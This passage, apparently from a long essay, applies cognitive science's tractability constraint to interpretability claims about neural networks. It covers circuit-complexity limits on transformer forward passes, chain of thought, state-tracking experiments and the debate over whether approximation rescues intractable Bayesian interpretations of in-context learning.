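Researchers can use the constraint to exclude a theory but never to confirm one. For example, the theory that diners always order the first topping on the menu is tractable but false. Infinitely many tractable functions are consistent with any finite set of observations, and nearly all of them are wrong. Van Rooij therefore treats tractability as one of several constraints that narrow down the candidate theories, alongside the data and, for some theorists, the assumption that people behave rationally.

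The constraint also gives little reason to prefer one school of cognitive science over another. Connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks, have used intractability as an argument against symbolic theories, and Bayesians, who model it as probabilistic inference, have used it against theories based on logic. But van Rooij points out that connectionist and Bayesian theories can be intractable too, and that even theories built on simple heuristics become intractable when scaled beyond toy domains. Her 2018 talk lists 15 reportedly intractable theories, on subjects from vision and planning to the learning of grammar. She thinks intractability normally results from stating a theory in very general terms. On this view, a hardness proof rules out a function only over the domain on which the theorist defined it, and the usual remedy is to look for a narrower domain.

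Besold and Robere proposed extending the rule to artificial intelligence. Their "Tractable AGI thesis" requires models of cognitive capacities in AI to be fixed-parameter tractable for parameters that are small in practice, on the grounds that computers, like brains, are finite systems. They had in mind models that people design, and suggested that designers use the thesis to decide whether a Bayesian model is worth further effort.

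## Applying the constraint to what a network is said to compute

Vilas and colleagues apply a constraint similar to Besold and Robere's to interpretations of trained networks. The function that an interpretation attributes to a network may be uncomputable, intractable, or impossible for the network's architecture (its general design, such as the transformer) to express with any weights. In the last case, the levels of explanation are inconsistent, because the network's parts cannot compute the function. Researchers can find this inconsistency without running the network, by comparing the claimed function with theorems about the architecture.

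The comparison needs a claim about a capacity, which is a function on a whole domain of inputs. Vilas and colleagues distinguish this from behaviour, which is what researchers observe on particular inputs. Suppose a model separates photographs of cats and dogs from photographs of furniture. It may have a general representation of animals, or it may rely on backgrounds that happened to differ in the training photographs. The behaviour is the same in both cases, and the theorems apply only once the researcher says which function the model computes.

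Their example of a precise claim is factual recall. They define the domain of facts as a finite set of triples, such as (France, capital, Paris), and treat it as a constant, so the claim easily passes the test. A network can store the whole domain as keys and values, and a perceptron layer compares the input with all the keys at once.

The claim would fail if it were slightly more ambitious. Suppose a researcher said that the model also supplies every attribute that follows logically from any number of conditions in its prompt, whatever their logical form. The model would then have to solve the satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard, and a single forward pass almost certainly cannot do that for every prompt.

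### The cognitive argument, rebuilt for a network

For a network, the argument behind the tractability constraint becomes:

1. In one forward pass, a network computes a function from inputs to outputs with a fixed number of layers and with numbers of limited precision.
2. An interpretation states that the network computes the function $f$ in one pass, correctly on every input of every length.
3. No network with those resources computes $f$ correctly on every input of every length.
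4. So the interpretation is false.

A neural network computes by construction, whereas the idea that human thinking is computation is a hypothesis that some philosophers reject. Researchers also don't have to guess the network's resources, as van Rooij did when she assumed 1,000 steps per second for the brain. A standard transformer with 70 billion weights performs roughly 70 billion multiplications for each token (a word or fragment of a word) it processes, plus some more to relate the tokens to each other.

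Rosenbloom, in *A Qualitative Comparative Evaluation of Cognitive and Generative Theories*, draws a different conclusion from this fixed amount of computation. He treats tractability as one criterion for judging theories of whole minds, and separates two questions: how running time grows with the amount of knowledge in the system, and whether the system finishes soon enough for its task. He argues that neither running nor training a generative network involves a combinatorial explosion, so only the second question remains for these networks. He is right about the networks, but someone interpreting a network can still attribute to it a combinatorially explosive computation that it does not perform. The rebuilt argument targets that mistake.

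The third premise differs most. Cognitive scientists assume that the brain is limited to roughly what computers can do in polynomial time, whereas researchers have proved a much tighter limit for transformers.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

The proofs compare transformers with logic circuits. A logic circuit is a fixed arrangement of gates, each of which takes in bits and outputs one bit. (Interpretability uses "circuit" in a different sense.) Its depth is the longest chain of gates from an input to the output, and its size is the number of gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least $k$ of its inputs are 1, or alternatively if at most $k$ are, for some fixed $k$. The class $\mathrm{TC}^0$ contains the yes-or-no problems that can be solved by threshold circuits whose depth is the same for every input length and whose size grows at most polynomially with that length.

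A circuit with constant depth can compute some functions that seem to require many sequential steps. One example is whether a string of 100 bits contains an odd number of ones. Someone who goes through the string and keeps a running answer needs 100 steps, each dependent on the one before, but a threshold circuit needs a depth of only two. In the first layer, 50 gates test whether there are at least 1, 3, 5, … or 99 ones, and another 50 test whether there are fewer than 2, 4, 6, … or 100. The output gate gives 1 if at least 51 of these gates do. If the string contains 37 ones, 19 gates of the first kind and 32 of the second give 1, for a total of 51, so the output is 1. If it contains 38, the numbers are 19 and 31, for a total of 50, so the output is 0.

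Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in $\mathrm{TC}^0$ in one forward pass. Each layer consists of a perceptron and an operation called attention, which gives each token a weighted average of information from other tokens. In *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) sketch the usual proof, which builds a small logic circuit for each piece of arithmetic in a layer and then connects the circuits for all the layers. Since the number of layers is fixed, the combined depth is fixed too. The circuits need threshold gates because attention averages over many tokens, and simpler gates cannot do that in constant depth.

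The theorem assumes that, for an input of $n$ tokens, each number inside the network has at most a number of bits proportional to $\log n$. That is enough to store the position of any token, which takes 18 bits in a text of 256,000 tokens, but not enough to store the whole text in one number. Without any such limit, a transformer could compute much more, but this would be unrealistic for the same reason as Siegelmann's networks, which use infinitely precise numbers. The exact limit doesn't matter much, because *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the result to levels of precision far beyond what is practical to compute with.

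Real networks store each number in a fixed number of bits, often 16 or 32, which makes them weaker. When a transformer spreads its attention evenly over a long enough text, the weight on each token becomes too small for a fixed number of bits to represent. With fixed precision, one pass can solve only problems in $\mathrm{AC}^0$, the class obtained by replacing threshold gates with gates for "and", "or" and "not". According to *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), widening the layers or appending blank tokens as extra workspace does not help, as long as both grow only polynomially.

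The other condition, uniformity, concerns how the circuits for different input lengths are related. A logic circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem for every length takes an infinite family of circuits. If the circuits can be unrelated, the family can give answers that no algorithm could compute. For example, the circuit for length $n$ could output whether the $n$th computer program ever stops. A family is uniform if a single program with very little memory can write out the circuit for any length. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem is about uniform circuits, so it can be compared with classes such as P and NP.

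*What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Lena Strobl and colleagues, 2023) surveys how these results developed. Earlier proofs used a simplified form of attention that averages only over the highest-scoring tokens, and placed transformers with this attention in non-uniform $\mathrm{TC}^0$. *Average-Hard Attention Transformers are Constant-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits* (Strobl, 2023) strengthened that result to uniform $\mathrm{TC}^0$. Merrill and Sabharwal covered softmax attention, the kind used in practice, and later tightened the uniformity condition.

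So researchers have proved that a forward pass stays inside $\mathrm{TC}^0$. In most cases they have not proved that a given problem lies outside it. Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote in August 2026 that it was still open whether $\mathrm{TC}^0$ equals P. The third premise therefore depends on conjectures, and which conjecture it needs depends on the function:

- For an NP-hard function, the premise needs $\mathrm{TC}^0 \neq$ NP. This follows from P ≠ NP but could be true even if P = NP, so the argument is on safer ground for a forward pass than for a brain.
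- For the hardest problems in P, it needs $\mathrm{TC}^0 \neq$ P. One such problem is to decide whether a list of if-then rules and facts is consistent, which a desktop computer does quickly even for long lists. The P-Cognition thesis would let a theorist credit people with solving it, but an interpretation that credits a single forward pass with solving it for every list is probably false.
- For networks with fixed precision, some exclusions need no conjecture. Deciding whether more than half of the bits in a string are ones is provably outside $\mathrm{AC}^0$.

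Merrill and Sabharwal link the limit to the parallelism that made transformers popular. A transformer processes all the tokens in a text in parallel, which makes it practical to train on huge amounts of text but leaves it with few sequential steps. They suggest that any equally parallel architecture will have similar limits.

### When the model writes out its reasoning

The theorem covers a single pass. If a model writes intermediate steps before its answer (a "chain of thought"), each new token becomes part of the input to the next pass, and Merrill and Sabharwal note that this violates their assumptions. How much more the model can then compute depends on how many steps it writes. The table gives the main results that Kolaitis and Sengupta collect, along with a result about automata from Merrill and Sabharwal's later paper *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023).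 All these results allow precision that grows with $\log n$, and some assume the simplified form of attention.

| Written steps for an input of length $n$ | What the model can compute |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in $\mathrm{TC}^0$ |
| about $\log n$ | still only problems in $\mathrm{TC}^0$ |
| about $n$ | at least everything a finite automaton can, at most what takes about $n^2$ steps |
| any polynomial in $n$ | exactly the problems in P |
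| no limit | anything a computer can compute |

Writing out intermediate steps lets a transformer compute more, even when its numerical precision is fixed. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that with $T$ steps, such a transformer can compute anything a logic circuit with $T$ gates can.

Researchers therefore have to state whether an interpretation describes one forward pass or the whole process that leads to an answer. If it describes a long written solution, the limit is polynomial time, the same constraint that P-Cognition places on people. Most interpretability experiments study single passes, where the limit is tighter.

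### A thousand moves in 32 layers

Suppose a text describes 1,000 rearrangements of five cups in a row, and a model with 32 layers gives the final order without writing anything first. A researcher proposes that the model tracks the order one move at a time, as a person watching the cups would.

The proposal can't be right for a single pass. A transformer processes all tokens together, layer by layer, and each token can use only what earlier tokens had computed by the end of the layer below. To work out the order after move 500, the model needs the order after move 499, which has to come from a lower layer. The model therefore runs out of layers after move 32 if each layer carries out one move, or after move 64 if the attention and the perceptron in each layer carry out one move each.

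The researcher might reply that one layer could process 32 moves at once. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) consider this possibility in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* and find that it requires an enormously wide network, unless the layer exploits some structure in the moves. A layer that only looked up the result would need an entry for every possible series of 32 moves. Five cups can be rearranged in 120 ways, so there are $120^{32}$ series, or about $3 \times 10^{66}$.

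Two moves in a row are equivalent to one combined move. Take three cups in the order ABC. Swapping the first two gives BAC, and then swapping the last two gives BCA. Together the swaps move the first cup to the end, and one can work this out without knowing what order the cups were in. So the model can combine moves 1 and 2, moves 3 and 4, and so on, all at the same time. The first round leaves 500 combined moves, and the next nine leave 250, 125, 63, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1. If each of the ten rounds takes one or two layers, 32 layers are more than enough.

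The two proposals attribute the same function to the network but different procedures. Counting layers is enough to rule out the step-by-step procedure, without relying on a conjecture. Ruling out the function is harder. David Barrington proved in 1986 that tracking rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in $\mathrm{NC}^1$, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth proportional to $\log n$. If $\mathrm{TC}^0 \neq \mathrm{NC}^1$, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track five cups correctly through sequences of every length. But this result concerns unlimited lengths, and *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) notes that at any single length, a large enough circuit can be a lookup table. Combining 256,000 moves in pairs would take only 18 rounds.

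### Shortcuts in theory and in training

Liu and colleagues generalised the pairwise method from cups to all finite automata. They call a network a shortcut if it uses far fewer than $T$ layers to reproduce what an automaton does over $T$ steps. They proved that a transformer of modest width can always do this with a number of layers proportional to $\log T$.

Many automata have even shallower shortcuts, for which the number of layers does not depend on $T$. Every automaton that can be built from counters that start again after reaching some number and memory cells that an input can reset has such a shortcut. For example, a single transformer layer can work out whether a light switch is on after a long series of presses by counting the presses and checking whether the count is odd. The standard exception is tracking five cups as they are rearranged, because the rearrangements do not break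 down into such parts. A shortcut of constant depth exists for this task only if $\mathrm{TC}^0 = \mathrm{NC}^1$.

These theorems are about which networks exist, so Liu and colleagues ran experiments to find out which ones training produces. They trained small transformers similar to GPT-2, with between 1 and 16 layers, on 19 automata. Each input was a random sequence of 100 symbols, and the model had to give the automaton's state after every symbol. The models saw at most a million sequences, a tiny fraction of the possible ones, so they could not have succeeded by memorising them. For each automaton, including the one for rearranging five objects, the best of 20 training runs at a sufficient depth got more than 99% of the answers right on new sequences. Automata with more complex structure needed more layers, as the theory predicts.

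The shortcuts were unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, though. The models that had learned the light-switch task became less accurate when sequences contained an unusual number of presses, as one would expect if they counted the presses and had rarely seen that count in training. Their accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. Recurrent networks, which do update a state one symbol at a time, stayed perfectly accurate on both tests, as did transformers trained to write out each state and attend mostly to recent tokens.

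Liu and colleagues looked at some attention patterns but did not work out in general which procedures their models had learned. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied this question for rearrangements of three and five objects. They generated a million sequences of 100 moves, trained language models on 90% of them and kept the rest for analysis. Most of their experiments used Pythia-160M, a small 12-layer language model.

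Before looking inside the models, the researchers listed four procedures found in or suggested by the theoretical literature, and predicted what each would look like under two kinds of measurement. In probing, they trained a simple classifier to read the current order from the model's internal values at a given layer. The share of positions at which the probe succeeds would grow linearly with depth if the model tracked the order one move at a time, and would roughly double with each layer if it combined moves in pairs. In activation patching, they changed the first move in a sequence, which changes the answer, and then restored the original internal values at one layer for the first $t$ tokens. If the original answer came back, the model was still using something in that stretch at that layer. If the model combined moves in pairs, the stretch they had to restore should get exponentially longer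 with depth.

Both measurements matched pairwise combination in some models and a previously unproposed variant in others. Models using the variant first computed whether the total number of swaps was even or odd, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then found the remaining information by a pairwise procedure. The order of the training data alone could determine which procedure a model learned. Models that used plain pairwise combination usually performed better on longer sequences.

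Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step tracking in any model. They also found no sign of the constant-depth procedure that exists for three objects. They caution that their measurements give necessary but not sufficient conditions for a procedure, so the models may be doing something more complicated that produces the same measurements.

Li and colleagues had trained their models to track rearrangements, so ordinary language models might work differently. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested three models without such training: Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B. A typical text lists the contents of seven boxes, then describes someone putting a watch into one box, removing a jar from another and moving an apple between two. It ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model has to continue with the objects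 now in that box.

If a model kept an up-to-date record of all the boxes, a probe on the last token should be able to locate each object. In CodeLlama-13B, such probes located fewer than 30% of the mentioned objects correctly, against about 12% for guessing. Probes that only had to detect whether an object was in the box in question were right nearly 90% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The model seems to collect the relevant information only once the relevant box has been specified. If it then applied the operations one after another, the box's earlier contents would become readable in earlier layers than its final contents, but they never did. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models gather information from the whole text in parallel.

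Tang and colleagues also traced how the models handle individual operations. When the text says that someone removed an object, the model attaches a kind of tag to the object that globally suppresses it as an answer. From this, they predicted mistakes that existing tests had not covered, confirmed that the models make them, and partly fixed them by cancelling the tag.

### Whether experiments make the constraint redundant

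A sceptic can object that interpretability researchers don't need the constraint. Cognitive scientists use it because they cannot record every neuron in a brain, or replace one neuron's activity and run the same thought again. Interpretability researchers can do both with a network. A true interpretation satisfies the constraint automatically, because the network already performs the computation it describes, and experiments can directly reveal that an interpretation is false.

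The experiments on state tracking give the sceptic a good deal of support. CodeLlama-13B has 40 layers, more than enough to apply three operations to some boxes one after another. The depth limit permitted the step-by-step interpretation, and only the probes counted against it. Similarly, no theorem rules out the constant-depth procedure for three objects, which Li and colleagues looked for and did not find. It is also unclear how often interpretations break the limits in practice. Vilas and colleagues describe this as a mistake that researchers could make inadvertently, and do not name a study that made it. (Claims that language models perform Bayesian inference are a possible case, as the exact version is NP-hard in general, but their defenders can reply that the models only approximate it.)

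When the constraint depends on a conjecture, an experiment could count against the constraint. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest training transformers on problems believed to be outside $\mathrm{TC}^0$. If a transformer generalised perfectly to harder cases than those it was trained on, they would take that as a hint that the problem is in $\mathrm{TC}^0$.

But experiments cover only the inputs that researchers try. For five objects there are about $8 \times 10^{207}$ sequences of 100 moves, and Li and colleagues kept 100,000 for analysis. Liu and colleagues say that testing whether their models are right on all sequences is computationally infeasible. Vilas and colleagues want researchers to ask how likely any given test is to reveal that a mechanism is absent. By that standard, a high score on sequences of 100 moves is weak evidence that a model tracks cups through sequences of any length.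 The theorem addresses that claim directly, but it assumes that $\mathrm{TC}^0 \neq \mathrm{NC}^1$.

Theory also helped the experimenters decide what to look for. Li and colleagues took the idea of pairwise combination from proofs about what transformers can compute, including those of Liu and colleagues, and designed their measurements to detect it. Watching people follow cups would not have suggested the idea. Their models have 12 layers and had to track 100 moves, so counting layers would have been enough to reject the one-move-at-a-time procedure before anyone trained a probe. This saves little work when the experiment takes a few days on a small model, but it would be more useful for a large model or one whose internals outsiders cannot inspect.

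Still, the limits that follow from the architecture can be very loose. If each layer completed one round of combining moves in pairs, twelve layers would be enough for 4,096 moves. The models that Li and colleagues trained were reliable only up to about the length of their training sequences, and beyond that their accuracy fell steeply. The claim that these models correctly track 1,000 moves would be consistent with the depth limit, but it took an experiment to show that it is false.

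## Whether "it only approximates" rescues an intractable interpretation

Someone who has attributed an intractable function to a network can answer a hardness proof by saying that the network only approximates the function. This reply is natural because training makes a network's errors rarer or smaller on average without eliminating them. The argument against intractable interpretations applies to the claim that a network computes a function correctly on every input of every length, so it doesn't seem to rule out the weaker claim that the network approximates the function.

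Cognitive scientists have long defended theories of the mind in the same way. Gentner's theory of analogy is intractable, and she and a colleague responded by accepting that people may find sub-optimal matches. Paul Thagard, who explains reasoning as a search for the most coherent set of beliefs, wrote that NP-hard problems "must be handled by computational approximation". In their paper on heuristics, van Rooij and colleagues argue that appealing to approximation doesn't save the original theory.

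### A network that counts covers

The earlier problem of choosing people who cover every friendship in a group (a vertex cover) illustrates the dispute, because finding the size of the smallest cover is NP-hard. *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2015) describes the standard heuristic, which picks any friendship, puts both friends in the cover, removes them from the group, and repeats until no friendships are left. The resulting cover is never more than twice the minimum size, because the chosen friendships have nobody in common. Every cover therefore needs a different person for each of these friendships, and the heuristic takes two.

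Suppose a network reads a list of friendships and outputs a number. One researcher thinks it computes the size of the smallest cover, and another thinks it runs the heuristic.

| Group | Smallest cover | Heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| three mutual friends | 2 | 2 |
| five mutual friends | 4 | 4 |
| one person with five friends who don't know each other | 1 | 2 |
| four people in a ring, each friends with both neighbours | 2 | 4 |

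The two interpretations agree on the first two groups, and on any collection of separate groups like them. They disagree on the last two, so the researchers can distinguish them by running the network on those. If it outputs 2 and 4, it doesn't compute the smallest cover. Saying that the network "approximates the smallest cover" doesn't help predict these outputs, because that description is compatible with both columns.

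Van Rooij and colleagues put the point generally. Suppose a theorist proposes an intractable function $f$ at the computational level and a heuristic $H$ at the algorithmic level. $H$ exactly computes some function $f_H$, and by the definition of a heuristic, $f_H(i) \neq f(i)$ for at least some inputs $i$. The theorist therefore makes two incompatible predictions for those inputs. $H$ also can't explain how the system arrives at $f(i)$ for them, since $H$ never produces it. The theorist can restore consistency by replacing $f$ with $f_H$, but then the theory no longer contains an intractable function. Van Rooij and colleagues leave it to the reader whether this replacement corrects the description of the capacity or describes a different capacity.

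For a network, the revised interpretation also has to meet the tighter limits on a forward pass. The heuristic runs in polynomial time, which would satisfy P-Cognition, but it makes its picks one after another. Someone who attributes it to a single pass still has to explain how hundreds of picks fit into a few dozen layers.

### Five attempts to keep the original function

Van Rooij and colleagues consider five ways a theorist might keep $f$. The simplest is to point out that the heuristic gave the right output on every input tested. They reply that it must fail on other inputs, or it would not be a heuristic. A researcher who tests only groups of three and five mutual friends sees correct outputs because the tests leave out the inputs on which the heuristic fails.

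Even if failures are rare, as the theorist might reply, a polynomial-time heuristic for an NP-hard function must fail on infinitely many inputs unless P = NP. If it failed on only finitely many, a programmer could store the right answers to those inputs in a table, check the table first, and run the heuristic on everything else. The table would have a fixed size, so the combined program would compute the function correctly on every input in polynomial time, which would imply P = NP.

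A more promising defence is that the heuristic $H$ is right on all the inputs that matter. Van Rooij and colleagues know of nobody who explicitly defends this, but they find it implicit in work that explains fast thinking by features of the environment. They accept that it could be true, provided the theorist says which inputs matter and why. But if $H$ is right on all of those inputs, then $f$ restricted to them is tractable, and the theorist has replaced the intractable function with a tractable one.

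One could also claim that the heuristic's output is always close to the right one, but then some NP-hard problems could be solved in polynomial time. Suppose that, for any group, a fast method returned a set that differed from a smallest cover by at most two people. In a group of 100, only 5,051 sets are that close to the returned set, including the set itself. A computer could check them all and keep the smallest cover. The same argument works for any fixed distance, and for any problem where a computer can quickly list the outputs near a given one and recognise the right one among them. Van Rooij and colleagues believe that many NP-hard functions, perhaps all, have this property.

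Finally, a system might use several heuristics, each of which explains part of the performance. Suppose a finite set of fast heuristics always included one that gave the right output. If there were also a fast way to pick that output, a computer could compute the function quickly by running them all. This is impossible for an NP-hard function unless P = NP. For vertex cover, picking is easy, because the right output is the smallest one that is a cover. So unless P = NP, no finite set of fast heuristics always includes a correct one for vertex cover.

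Lowering the standard of success does not automatically make a problem tractable. Van Rooij and colleagues discuss a version of satisfiability that remains intractable even though it asks only for an assignment that meets a chosen number of the conditions. Restricting the inputs can make satisfiability tractable without any loss of exactness. If each condition mentions at most two variables, deciding whether an assignment can meet all the conditions is tractable.

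### How rare the errors can be

The reply about finitely many errors is correct but weaker than it looks, because a network that is wrong on one input in a million, the kind people call nearly always right, makes infinitely many errors over all input lengths. *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (Hemaspaandra and Williams, 2012) collects complexity theorists' results on rarer and more frequent errors. The table shows what would follow if some polynomial-time heuristic for an NP-hard problem made at most a given number of errors on inputs of length $n$.

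| Number of errors at length $n$ | Consequence |
|---|---|
| at most polynomial in $n$ | P = NP |
| at most quasi-polynomial, such as $n^{\log n}$ | every problem in NP has a quasi-polynomial-time algorithm, and EXP = NEXP |
| at most $2^{n^{\varepsilon}}$ for every $\varepsilon > 0$, once $n$ is large enough | the polynomial hierarchy collapses |
| about $2^{n^{1/k}}$ for one fixed $k$ | none; some NP-complete problems have such heuristics |

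(EXP = NEXP is the counterpart of P = NP for exponential time. The polynomial hierarchy is a tower of classes built on top of NP, and a collapse would mean that it has only finitely many distinct levels. Most complexity theorists expect neither.)

The first row is much stronger than the lemma about finitely many errors, since it allows a growing number of errors at every length. But all these error counts are tiny compared with the number of possible inputs. For $k = 2$ and inputs of 10,000 bits, the last row allows $2^{100}$ errors among $2^{10000}$ inputs, or one in $2^{9900}$. None of these theorems rules out a heuristic that is wrong on one input in a million.

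Counting errors can also be misleading. Suppose we pad each instance of an NP-complete problem with a long row of ones, so that an instance of length $m$ becomes an input of length about $m^k$. Almost no strings of length $n$ have this form, so a program that always answers "no", without examining its input, is wrong on at most about $2^{n^{1/k}}$ of them. Hemaspaandra and Williams themselves describe this as a weakness of simple error counts.

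Anyone who claims that a network is nearly always right must therefore state which inputs count, and how much. *Average-Case Complexity*, a monograph by Bogdanov and Trevisan, defines a heuristic algorithm's error probability relative to a specified distribution of inputs. The choice of distribution matters a great deal. Hemaspaandra and Williams note that programs for satisfiability need exponential time on random formulas but solve a huge variety of formulas from industry, including some that engineers used to validate parts of an Intel processor.

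They suggest that industrial formulas are easier because engineers build complex systems out of repeated parts, so a short description can generate the whole formula. But some very compressible formulas are probably hard too, since a quasi-polynomial-time method for all of them would prove EXP = NEXP. The theorist therefore has to find the particular structure that makes real inputs easy, not just say that they have structure.

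So the theorist who says that failures are rare can be right. The claim "on 99% of inputs drawn from this distribution, the network outputs $f$" may be true and useful even when $f$ is NP-hard. But it doesn't describe what the network does on the remaining 1%, or the procedure that produces the outputs.

### Close in value, close in form, or probably right

"Approximates" can also describe how good each output is. In the vertex cover example, closeness can mean having a similar size or containing the same people. In a network made of 100 separate copies of the person with five friends, the smallest cover consists of the 100 popular people. The heuristic returns those 100 and one friend of each. Its cover is still only twice as large as necessary, but it contains 100 people who aren't in the smallest one.

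The argument about nearby outputs rules out a guarantee of the second kind, for any fixed number of wrong people, but it does not rule out the factor-of-two guarantee. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that intractable functions are not tractably approximable under reasonable definitions of approximation. This is too strong, because closeness in value is a reasonable definition and the heuristic achieves it. However, the Unique Games Conjecture, for which OpenAI released a computer-checked proof in October 2026, implies that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a constant factor below two unless P = NP.

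For other problems, every kind of approximation is hard. Kwisthout examines the problem of finding the most probable explanation of some evidence in a Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, such as diseases and symptoms, with tables that give the probability of each variable's values given the variables that directly influence it. The task is to find the most probable combination of diseases given a patient's symptoms. Kwisthout distinguishes four kinds of approximation and finds that all of them are intractable in general:

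- **Value.** It is NP-hard to guarantee a combination whose probability is within any constant factor of the best one's.
- **Form.** It is NP-hard to guarantee the right value for even a single variable.
- **Rank.** It is NP-hard to guarantee one of the $m$ most probable combinations, for any constant $m$.
- **Expectation.** No fast randomised method finds the best combination with a probability usefully above one half on every input, unless fast randomised methods exist for all of NP.

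The last kind is easy to confuse with being right on most inputs. A randomised method makes random choices while it runs, and Kwisthout's result concerns its chance of success on each input. A forward pass normally involves no random choices. It always gives the same output for a given input, so its error rate is an average over inputs.

Kwisthout also argued that approximation by value, form or rank requires a diagram close to a tree. That theorem assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI refuted in October 2026, so it no longer rules anything out. The four general results are unaffected because they rely only on P ≠ NP or the similar assumption about randomised methods.

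### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

The best-known interpretation of a neural network that relies on the appeal to approximation concerns in-context learning. This is the ability of a language model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. On the Bayesian account, which *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) traces to work by Xie and colleagues in 2021 and extends to large models, the model infers a hidden concept $c$ from the prompt $x$ and predicts the continuation $y$ accordingly:

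$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(y \mid x, c)\, p(c \mid x)$$

Suppose each prompt records the tosses of a coin that comes up 1 with probability 0.2 or 0.8, and that both kinds of coin are equally common. After three ones and a zero, the second kind is 16 times as probable as the first. The probability that the next toss is 1 is then $(16 \times 0.8 + 1 \times 0.2)/17$, or about 0.76. This exact Bayesian inference is easy because the predictor only needs to count ones and zeros.

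Approximate inference in Bayesian networks is hard in general. Kwisthout's *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* sets out the main results. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that computing probabilities in a Bayesian network is NP-hard. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that estimating a probability given some evidence is also NP-hard for any guaranteed error below 0.5. Always answering 0.5 guarantees an error of at most 0.5, so it is NP-hard to guarantee anything better than this constant guess does.

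Estimation is easier in some cases. Without evidence, a computer can simulate the network many times and count how often an event occurs. With evidence, it can discard the simulations that contradict the evidence and count how often the event occurs in the rest, but this is slow when the evidence is improbable. For a language model, the evidence is the prompt, and long prompts are extremely improbable. Even a particular series of 100 fair coin tosses would occur in only about one in $10^{30}$ simulations.

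In *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (2011), Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij agree that minds probably use inexact algorithms, but deny that this makes a Bayesian theory of the mind tractable, since approximating an intractable Bayesian computation is usually intractable too. They recommend restricting the inputs instead. For example, finding the most probable explanation is tractable when the diagram is sufficiently tree-like.

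### The case for approximate Bayesians

Bayesian cognitive scientists knew that their models were intractable. In 2006, Nick Chater, Joshua Tenenbaum and Alan Yuille wrote that full Bayesian computations are intractable at the scale of real-world problems, and proposed looking to machine learning and statistics for fast approximate algorithms that the mind might use. Adam Sanborn, Thomas Griffiths and Daniel Navarro later proposed such algorithms for how people learn categories. These researchers do name an $H$, which makes their theories testable.

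They can also object that the hardness results cover every possible Bayesian network. *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network* (2011) warns against concluding from the proofs that exact and approximate inference are "equally hard". Engineers can't solve many problems in fluid mechanics exactly, but their approximate methods work well on large classes of them. Kwisthout and colleagues don't dispute this. They say that approximate algorithms do well on inputs for which the problem is tractable, but that the theory covers far more inputs than these. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether theorists must identify the tractable inputs before calling a theory tractable. Kwisthout and colleagues have the stronger position, because without that step nobody can tell which predictions the theory makes for new inputs.

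The Bayesian could also appeal to sampling. Princeton LIPS's *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* notes that, under reasonable assumptions, a computer can quickly draw samples from some distributions whose probabilities it cannot quickly compute. A mind could perhaps work this way, with each judgement as one sample. This helps less with a language model, because its forward pass outputs an explicit probability for every possible next token.

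Resource-rational analysis goes further and builds the limits into the theory. It assumes that a system makes the best use of limited time and memory, so the theory's prediction is the output of the best affordable procedure and not the ideal answer. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) applies this kind of analysis to transformers. In the terms used above, it replaces $f$ with $f_H$ and gives a reason to expect that particular $H$. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues object that this moves the intractability from thinking to evolution, which has to find the procedure; for a network, training would have to find it. (Some theorists say instead that the system only behaves "as if" it did the calculation, a defence that depends on what one wants from an explanation.)

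### Where networks match the Bayesian prediction

Recent experiments on small transformers support the Bayesian account for tasks where the exact answer is computable. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, 2025) reports that small transformers reproduce exact Bayesian answers to within a thousandth of a bit on tasks they could not have memorised. The errors of multi-layer perceptrons of similar capacity are orders of magnitude larger. *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?* (Reuter, Rudner and colleagues, 2025) found that transformers trained to do Bayesian inference on more complex statistical models perform about as well as the best standard approximate methods.

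Such agreement could hide a difference elsewhere, as it did with the groups of three and five friends. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) therefore worked out what an ideal Bayesian predictor would do in unfamiliar situations and checked whether transformers did the same. In one test, they trained a transformer on sequences whose tokens each stood for a pair of independent symbols, then scrambled which token stood for which pair. The ideal predictor keeps assuming the original assignment and never recovers. After 1,024 tokens, it was losing 2.299 bits per token compared with a predictor that knew the source, and the transformer was losing 2.309. This close match in failure is better evidence for the Bayesian interpretation than a good score on familiar sequences would be.

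Another of their experiments separates the function a network computes from the procedure it uses. Each sequence used a new, hidden table that assigned 16 labels to pairs of symbols. The ideal predictor averages over all possible tables, of which there are about 21 trillion, or 259 million if one ignores differences in how the symbols are numbered. After 1,024 tokens, its excess loss over a predictor that knew the source was 0.0378 bits. Two eight-layer transformers came close, with 0.0402 and 0.0397. None of the transformers in the study has more than 26 million weights, so they almost certainly don't go through the tables one by one for each token. They may use a faster exact method or a good heuristic. Feder and Urbanke write that "agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation", and propose looking inside the networks for the statistics a Bayesian predictor would need.

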